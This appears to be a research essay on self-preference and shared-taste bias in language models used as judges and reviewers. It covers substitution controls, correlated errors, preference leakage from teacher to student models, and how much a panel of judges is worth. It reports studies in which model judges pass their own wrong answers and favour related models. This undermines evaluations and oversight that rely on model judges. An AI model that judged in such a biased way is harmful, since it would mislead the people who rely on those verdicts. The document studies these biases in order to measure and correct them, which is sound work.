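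If substitutes come from models weaker than the judge, their mistakes will be easier to spot, and the judge will seem to favour itself. If they come from stronger models, the opposite happens. The results on exam questions fit this. Among the Qwen judges, the remaining preference rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. Among the Llama judges, it rises from −12.6 for the smallest to +23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The rise could mean that self-preference grows with ability, or that larger models write more convincing wrong answers.

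GPT-4's result on news summaries probably arose because the substitutes, which came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, were too good. A summary counted as inferior if it lost to the reference summary, however narrowly, so GPT-4 may have preferred the substitutes because they were better than its own summaries.

Roytburg and colleagues reply that the substitutes were about as capable as the judges overall. Across judges and datasets, a judge's rate of beating the reference correlated at 0.85 with its substitutes' average rate. But two models that solve equally many problems can still differ in how plausible their mistakes are. Easy datasets also raise every model's success rate, which would produce some correlation even if the substitutes were poorly matched to the judges.

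They then repeated the analysis with only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, and again with only those substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. These are the differences for five of the eleven judges, in percentage points, averaged over mathematics, programming and exam questions, with standard errors in brackets:

| Judge | All substitutes | Two models closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
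|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (3.8) | +7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +3.9 (3.9) | +11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +2.1 (3.2) | +13.5 (2.3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −6.1 (1.0) | −4.8 (2.1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.6 (1.6) | −4.6 (2.2) | −9.1 (2.4) |

The three versions seem to differ for the strongest judges, although Roytburg and colleagues consider them consistent. When the substitutes come from models of similar accuracy, Qwen2.5 32B's preference falls by two thirds and only Qwen2.5 72B's stays more than two standard errors above zero. Part of the preference in the main results may therefore come from using weaker substitutes. The first column doesn't exactly match the main results, which average 16.5 points for Qwen2.5 72B, so it is safer to compare the columns with one another than with the earlier table.

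An outside judge would help more than closer matching. If a judge that wrote neither wrong answer also prefers the first to the second, the first is probably more convincing. Subtracting the outside judge's preference from the original judge's gives a two-by-two contrast restricted to wrong answers.

### Uncertain labels and small samples

For translation, truthfulness and general instructions, there was no programmatic check for which answer was worse, so the labels came from a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2 labelled the news summaries. If a label is wrong, the judge's answer that was labelled worse was the better one, and the judge was right to vote for it.

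Pairs of the three labelling models had agreement scores between 0.60 and 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such agreement is reassuring only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, three judges with that correlation would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be biased and recommend human labels for future work.

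The mathematics problems have reliable labels, but few are usable because strong models rarely get them wrong. The judges whose self-preference matters most therefore provide the least data. Qwen2.5 72B has 20 items and the 32B model has 24. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points for Qwen2.5 72B, so its true preference could be from 10 to 30 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the range is about −2 to 21, so its non-significant result is weak evidence about whether the preference exists.

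The average can also hide large differences between reference models. Gemma 2 27B's preference in mathematics averages only 1.4 points, but it ranges from +23.6 against one reference model to −36.1 against another. Much of that range may be chance, because there are so few items.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes two other attempts to deal with the problem of hard questions. Yang and colleagues screened out poor judges and found that eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Guey and Bougault used a program to check the answers and found no self-preference in four model families, though they couldn't rule out effects smaller than 13 points.

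### When a judge shares the mistake

A judge may also mark its own wrong answer correct because it makes the same mistake when grading. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will write "Sydney" and later mark "Sydney" correct. It needn't recognise the answer as its own, and it would mark the same answer correct if another model had written it. The thought experiment in the forum discussion of the paper by Panickssery and colleagues relies on the same idea.

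Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

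*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an example from a set of hard science questions. Four models from different families all calculated 2,500 revolutions for a problem whose correct answer was 3,536, because they set it up in the same wrong way.

Kim and colleagues also used each judge's own answers as the answer key and gave other models credit for every answer that matched. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because matching mistakes counted as correct. Any judge used this way would give itself full marks, whatever it thought of its own writing, because its answers would always match the key.

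A judge that ignores authorship can also get a positive result in the control, because some substitutes contain the same mistakes as its own answers. Suppose a judge always votes for an answer that matches its own and picks at random when neither does. It votes for its own wrong answers 100% of the time. If 60% of the substitutes contain the same mistake, it votes for substitutes 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80% of the time. The control then shows a self-preference of 20 points, as large as Qwen2.5 72B's in mathematics.

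Matching on the identical wrong answer removes this effect, because the judge's confidence in that answer applies equally to the substitute and its own response. In the example, the difference falls to zero. In the actual results, it stayed well above zero for three of the eleven judges: 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Confidence in the final answer therefore doesn't fully explain these judges' preference for their own wrong answers.

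The judges may favour their own wrong answers without recognising their own text. Two solutions can reach the same wrong number by different routes, and a judge may find its own route more convincing because it would reason that way again. One model may also argue for the shared mistake more persuasively, or in a style the judge prefers. If the preference had fallen to zero, that wouldn't have proved the shared-belief explanation either, because identical wrong answers are also more alike in plausibility. Matching also keeps only mistakes that at least two models made, which may differ from those that only one model made.

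Other experiments suggest that a judge's beliefs do affect its verdicts. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges given their own answer as a reference judged better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. That analysis excluded cases in which a model checked its own work, so the pattern can't be explained by models recognising their own text.

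*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design to study errors on medical images. Six small models each judged whether wrong answers by all six were correct, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how readily each judge accepts answers and how readily judges in general accept each author's errors. This removes the average difference in plausibility that the substitution control leaves in.

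All six models still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. The format may explain why these results differ from the negative results for small models in Roytburg's study. Jin's judges saw one wrong answer by itself, while Roytburg's saw a correct answer beside it.

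Jin and colleagues then had the models solve the same questions again without seeing the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, a model that had been wrong gave the same or a compatible wrong answer. Much of the effect could therefore come from judges still believing their own particular mistakes, and adjusting for an author's average plausibility doesn't remove that agreement.

A more direct test would show an incorrect response to the model that wrote it and to other models that had independently made the same mistake. If the author accepts the response no more often than the other models do, after adjusting for each judge's severity, the shared mistake is enough to explain the acceptance. If the author accepts it more often, something else about the response, such as its reasoning or style, must appeal to the author.

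## Telling self-preference from family resemblance and shared taste

A judge may give its own papers extra credit because it recognises its own text, or because it favours any text it finds predictable. It may also favour the writing of all its developer's models, of models that learned from its output, or of any model that works much as it does. Its own papers benefit in all five cases, so the scores a model gives itself can't separate these explanations. Its scores for other authors can:

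| Source of the extra credit | Papers that get it | Papers to add to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one's own text | Only the judge's own, and only when it identifies them | The judge's own papers that it takes for someone else's |
| Liking predictable text | Any paper the judge finds predictable | Equally predictable papers by unrelated authors |
| Family resemblance | Papers by any model from the judge's developer | Papers by a sibling model |
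| Training on another model's output | Papers by models that learned from the judge's text, whoever built them | Papers by copies of one base model with different teachers |
| Functional similarity | Papers by any model that makes the same mistakes, in proportion to the overlap | Papers by unrelated models, some similar to the judge and some not |

Suppose a judge scores its own papers 1.0 point higher than its severity and the papers' quality explain, a sibling model's papers 0.7 points higher, and unrelated models' papers no higher. Only about 0.3 points then seem to depend on the judge being the author. A study that left out the sibling would report the full point as self-preference.

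Several explanations can be true at once. A model trained on another model's output will write text that the other model predicts well, and models from one developer usually share training data.

### Recognition and predictability

Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to self-recognition in 2024. Pombal and colleagues later asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then divided each judge's own answers into those it recognised and those it didn't. In programming, when judges recognised a failed answer as their own, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as they passed unrelated models' failed answers. When they didn't recognise their own failed answer, the ratio was 0.72.

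This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge may also label a program as its own because the program looks correct. Such a judge would tend to pass the programs it labels as its own and fail the others, even without favouritism. If the judge also overrates other models' programs that it mistakes for its own, actual authorship does not explain the overrating.

Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference might be a side effect of favouring predictable text. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Almost every judge they tested favoured answers with lower perplexity, and judges tended to assign lower perplexity to their own answers.

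Later results suggest that predictability is part of the explanation. Adjusting for it removed much of the family preference in Awuni's study. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar perplexity, the ratio of false passes among the most predictable quarter was still 1.48 in programming but only 1.03 in medical conversations. Even the 1.48 may include some effect of predictability, since a judge's own answers could be the most predictable within that quarter.

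*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges' choices between answers in different languages. Differences in perplexity correlated with judges' preferences at only about −0.3 to −0.4, accounting for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, judges were also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

### Siblings, teachers and students

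Judges sometimes favor a sibling model's papers nearly as much as their own. On Pombal's instruction prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort wrongly passed its own failures 1.63 times as often as unrelated models' failures. For its sibling, Claude Haiku, the ratio was 1.53. At the default setting, neither ratio was clearly above 1. Ansari's clinical study also found that judges ranked a sibling's answers almost as generously as their own.

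In *Preference Leakage* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Li, Sun and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of the developer. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B, so "students" with the same base model differed only in their teacher. Each teacher judged the students in pairs on 1,305 questions from two benchmarks.

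The main measure compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates from both judges. If its teacher gives it 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the result is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The preference leakage score averages this over the two students:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
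| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues call the bias widespread, but all the large scores involve Gemini. Perhaps only Gemini favours its own students. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes, so that each favours the other's students as much as its own. The scores fit both explanations, and telling the two apart would require a judge unrelated to all three teachers.

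The preference depended more on the source of the training data than on the developer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral as the base model, and they also had the trained students teach a second generation. The original teachers still favoured the second-generation students descended from them, with preference scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the experiment. When the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the first-generation students, the score fell to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was only 2.8%.

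Recognition doesn't seem to explain these results. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, at or below chance. A small classifier could tell the three groups of answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers still carried traces of their teachers. In a later run, having another model neutralise the style of the answers cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so judges can apparently respond to a familiar style even when they can't identify its source.

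### Similar models from different companies

Two models can also be alike without any known connection. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. They found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

A shared developer is a poor guide to this kind of similarity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the errors of nine judges from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The two pairs of judges from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for other pairs. The three highest correlations were between judges from different developers, with the highest, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of judges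 from other developers may therefore include the models most similar to the author model.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If their tastes converge too, same-answer comparisons will show less self-preference, because the outside judges will favour an answer for the same reasons its author does. The models' shared preference for model-written text could grow at the same time.

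### A taste that every model judge shares

Suppose papers by model A, model B and human authors are equally good, and human raters give them all 6.0. Every model judge adds one point to any model-written paper, and A adds another half point to its own. Judge B is half a point stricter than A, and judge C is half a point more lenient:

| | A's papers | B's papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
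| Judge A | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Judge B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Judge C | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Human raters | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

An analyst can detect A's self-preference from the model judges' scores alone, because only A scores its own papers above B's. But all three model judges also score B's papers one point above papers written by people. Without the human raters, the analyst would include that point in the paper effect and so mistake it for quality. Adding ten more model judges with the same taste would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

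Comparing Judge C's scores with human scores reveals the shared taste. C scores B's papers one point higher than people's papers, while human raters score the two groups equally, so the two-by-two contrast between C and the human raters is 1.0. The contrast doesn't show whether C overvalues model-written papers or people undervalue them.

A standard built from other models also fails to detect shared taste. Chen and colleagues took the gold judgments for their DBG score from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so any taste those models share with the tested judge cancels out.

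In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on students' answers in a programming course. Three researchers scored all the feedback out of 10 without knowing who had written it, and o1 scored it too. The researchers' scores averaged 7.9 for the assistants and 8.5 for o1. Compared with the researchers, o1 scored the assistants lower and itself higher, so its severity can't explain both differences.

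The paper calls this self-preference. But o1 was the only model involved, so the result could equally reflect a general preference for model-written feedback. Scores from a second model judge would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Model-written papers at a simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a scientific conference in *LLM-REVal*. DeepSeek models wrote 100 papers using keywords from 100 human-written ICLR submissions, and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed all 200. The model-written papers averaged 6.21 on a 10-point scale and the human-written ones 5.94. Because many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold of 6, this small gap led to acceptance rates of 78% for the model-written papers and 49% for the human-written ones.

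GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also reviewed papers on three of the ten topics. The model-written papers led by 0.26 points with DeepSeek-R1 as reviewer, 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.35 with Gemini. DeepSeek's gap is almost exactly the average of the other two, so there is no sign that it favored its own family. Either the model-written papers were better, or all three reviewers shared a taste for them.

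The papers might well have looked better because real data didn't limit how impressive their results could be. To save time, the writing system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments.

In *LLM-REVal*, two human readers compared the quality of the papers in each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, without being told which paper a model had written. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the model-written paper in 10, and judged the other 3 to be ties. Overall, the readers disagreed with DeepSeek-R1, which had scored the model-written papers in these pairs 0.8 points higher on average.

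The check is weaker evidence about the other 85 pairs. Choosing the largest gaps also selects the cases in which the reviewer most overrated the model-written paper or underrated the human one. The readers' preference for human papers is uncertain too, since a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Six of the 13 readers had never reviewed a paper, and three had co-written the study.

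Scores for rewritten papers provide some further evidence of a shared taste. The average score of a group of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text. The polishing was meant to leave the content unchanged, but the papers may have deserved part of the increase for clearer prose.

### A same-family test that found nothing

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested a panel of judges for family preference. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and had 12 AI systems review the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then decided whether each review had caught each error. Eight of the systems used models from a single developer, which had also made one of the judges.

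For each of these eight systems, Zubeldia and colleagues took the share of errors that the same-family judge credited the system with catching and subtracted the average share credited by the other two judges. They then adjusted for how generous each judge was overall. The average difference was −1.31 percentage points in astrophysics (95% interval −2.36 to −0.34) and −0.05 in machine learning (−0.73 to 0.65). Family preference would have made these differences positive.

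The split votes also show no sign of family preference. When only one judge credited a system with catching an error, that judge should belong to the system's family a third of the time by chance, and more often if judges favored their own family. The actual shares were 16.9% of 65 cases in astrophysics and 24.3% of 70 in machine learning.

This is good evidence against family preference on this task, but the judges had little opportunity to apply their own taste. They had a list of the inserted errors and only needed to look for them in each review, and their votes correlated at 0.90 or higher. A second panel from the same three developers decided whether general complaints about the unaltered papers were justified. Its members agreed much less, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, and the test for family preference didn't cover them.

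Zubeldia and colleagues also say that the test can detect only a preference specific to one judge. If all three judges liked a certain style of review, the test would miss it.

A small human check hints at a different kind of shared error, leniency. One of the researchers made the same decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a system with catching an error and the researcher had not, so the detection rate for this paper was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the researcher's. Five cases from one annotator are weak evidence, but if the researcher was right, the panel's shared leniency is larger than any family preference that the intervals allow.

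### How many votes a panel is worth

Even without a shared taste, shared mistakes reduce what a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, Kohli calculates the effective number of independent votes as:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

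All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers reduced the effective number to 1.93. Asking all nine judges to reason before answering reduced it to 1.94.

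A panel can reduce the effect of one judge's self-preference. In Pombal's programming test, a majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5, cut GPT-5's ratio of false passes from 20 to 4.2. The remaining excess may not be self-preference, because Pombal and colleagues found that every judge had more trouble spotting the mistakes of stronger models.

The effective number of votes doesn't measure shared taste, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. If every paper in a study is model-written and every judge adds a point to each one, the judges' errors can still be uncorrelated. The formula would then give nine independent votes for nine judges, even though their average would be a point too high.

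### What human raters add and cost

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer to each question was defined as the majority view of 100 people from the same crowd. A mistake that most of them shared would count as correct. Human raters can still help detect a taste that models share, as long as the raters don't share it too.

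They also take a lot of work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues each scored 360 pieces of feedback, after three rounds of practice and discussion. Zubeldia and colleagues limited their human check to one paper because of the effort involved.

Detecting a shared taste of 0.3 points, about the size of the gap in *LLM-REVal*, would take roughly 340 human reviews. This estimate assumes that the noise in a human score has a variance of 1.27, as in the 2014 NeurIPS data, and that the noise in a model's score has a variance of 0.64, as in the earlier examples. If one person and one model each score N model-written and N human-written papers, the standard error of the contrast is √[2 × (1.27 + 0.64) / N]. For 0.3 points to be two standard errors from zero, N must be about 170, or 340 papers in total. Adding model judges could reduce the number of human reviews to about 230 at best, because most of the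 noise comes from the human scores.

A sensible design therefore has models score every paper and people score a random sample of each kind, with the human raters unaware of who wrote the papers. Choosing only papers to which the models gave surprising scores would exaggerate the disagreement between models and people. The human raters also have to score the papers themselves. *LLM-REVal* notes that some conference reviewers have a language model write their reviews despite rules against it, and an analyst who records those scores as human will underestimate the models' shared taste.
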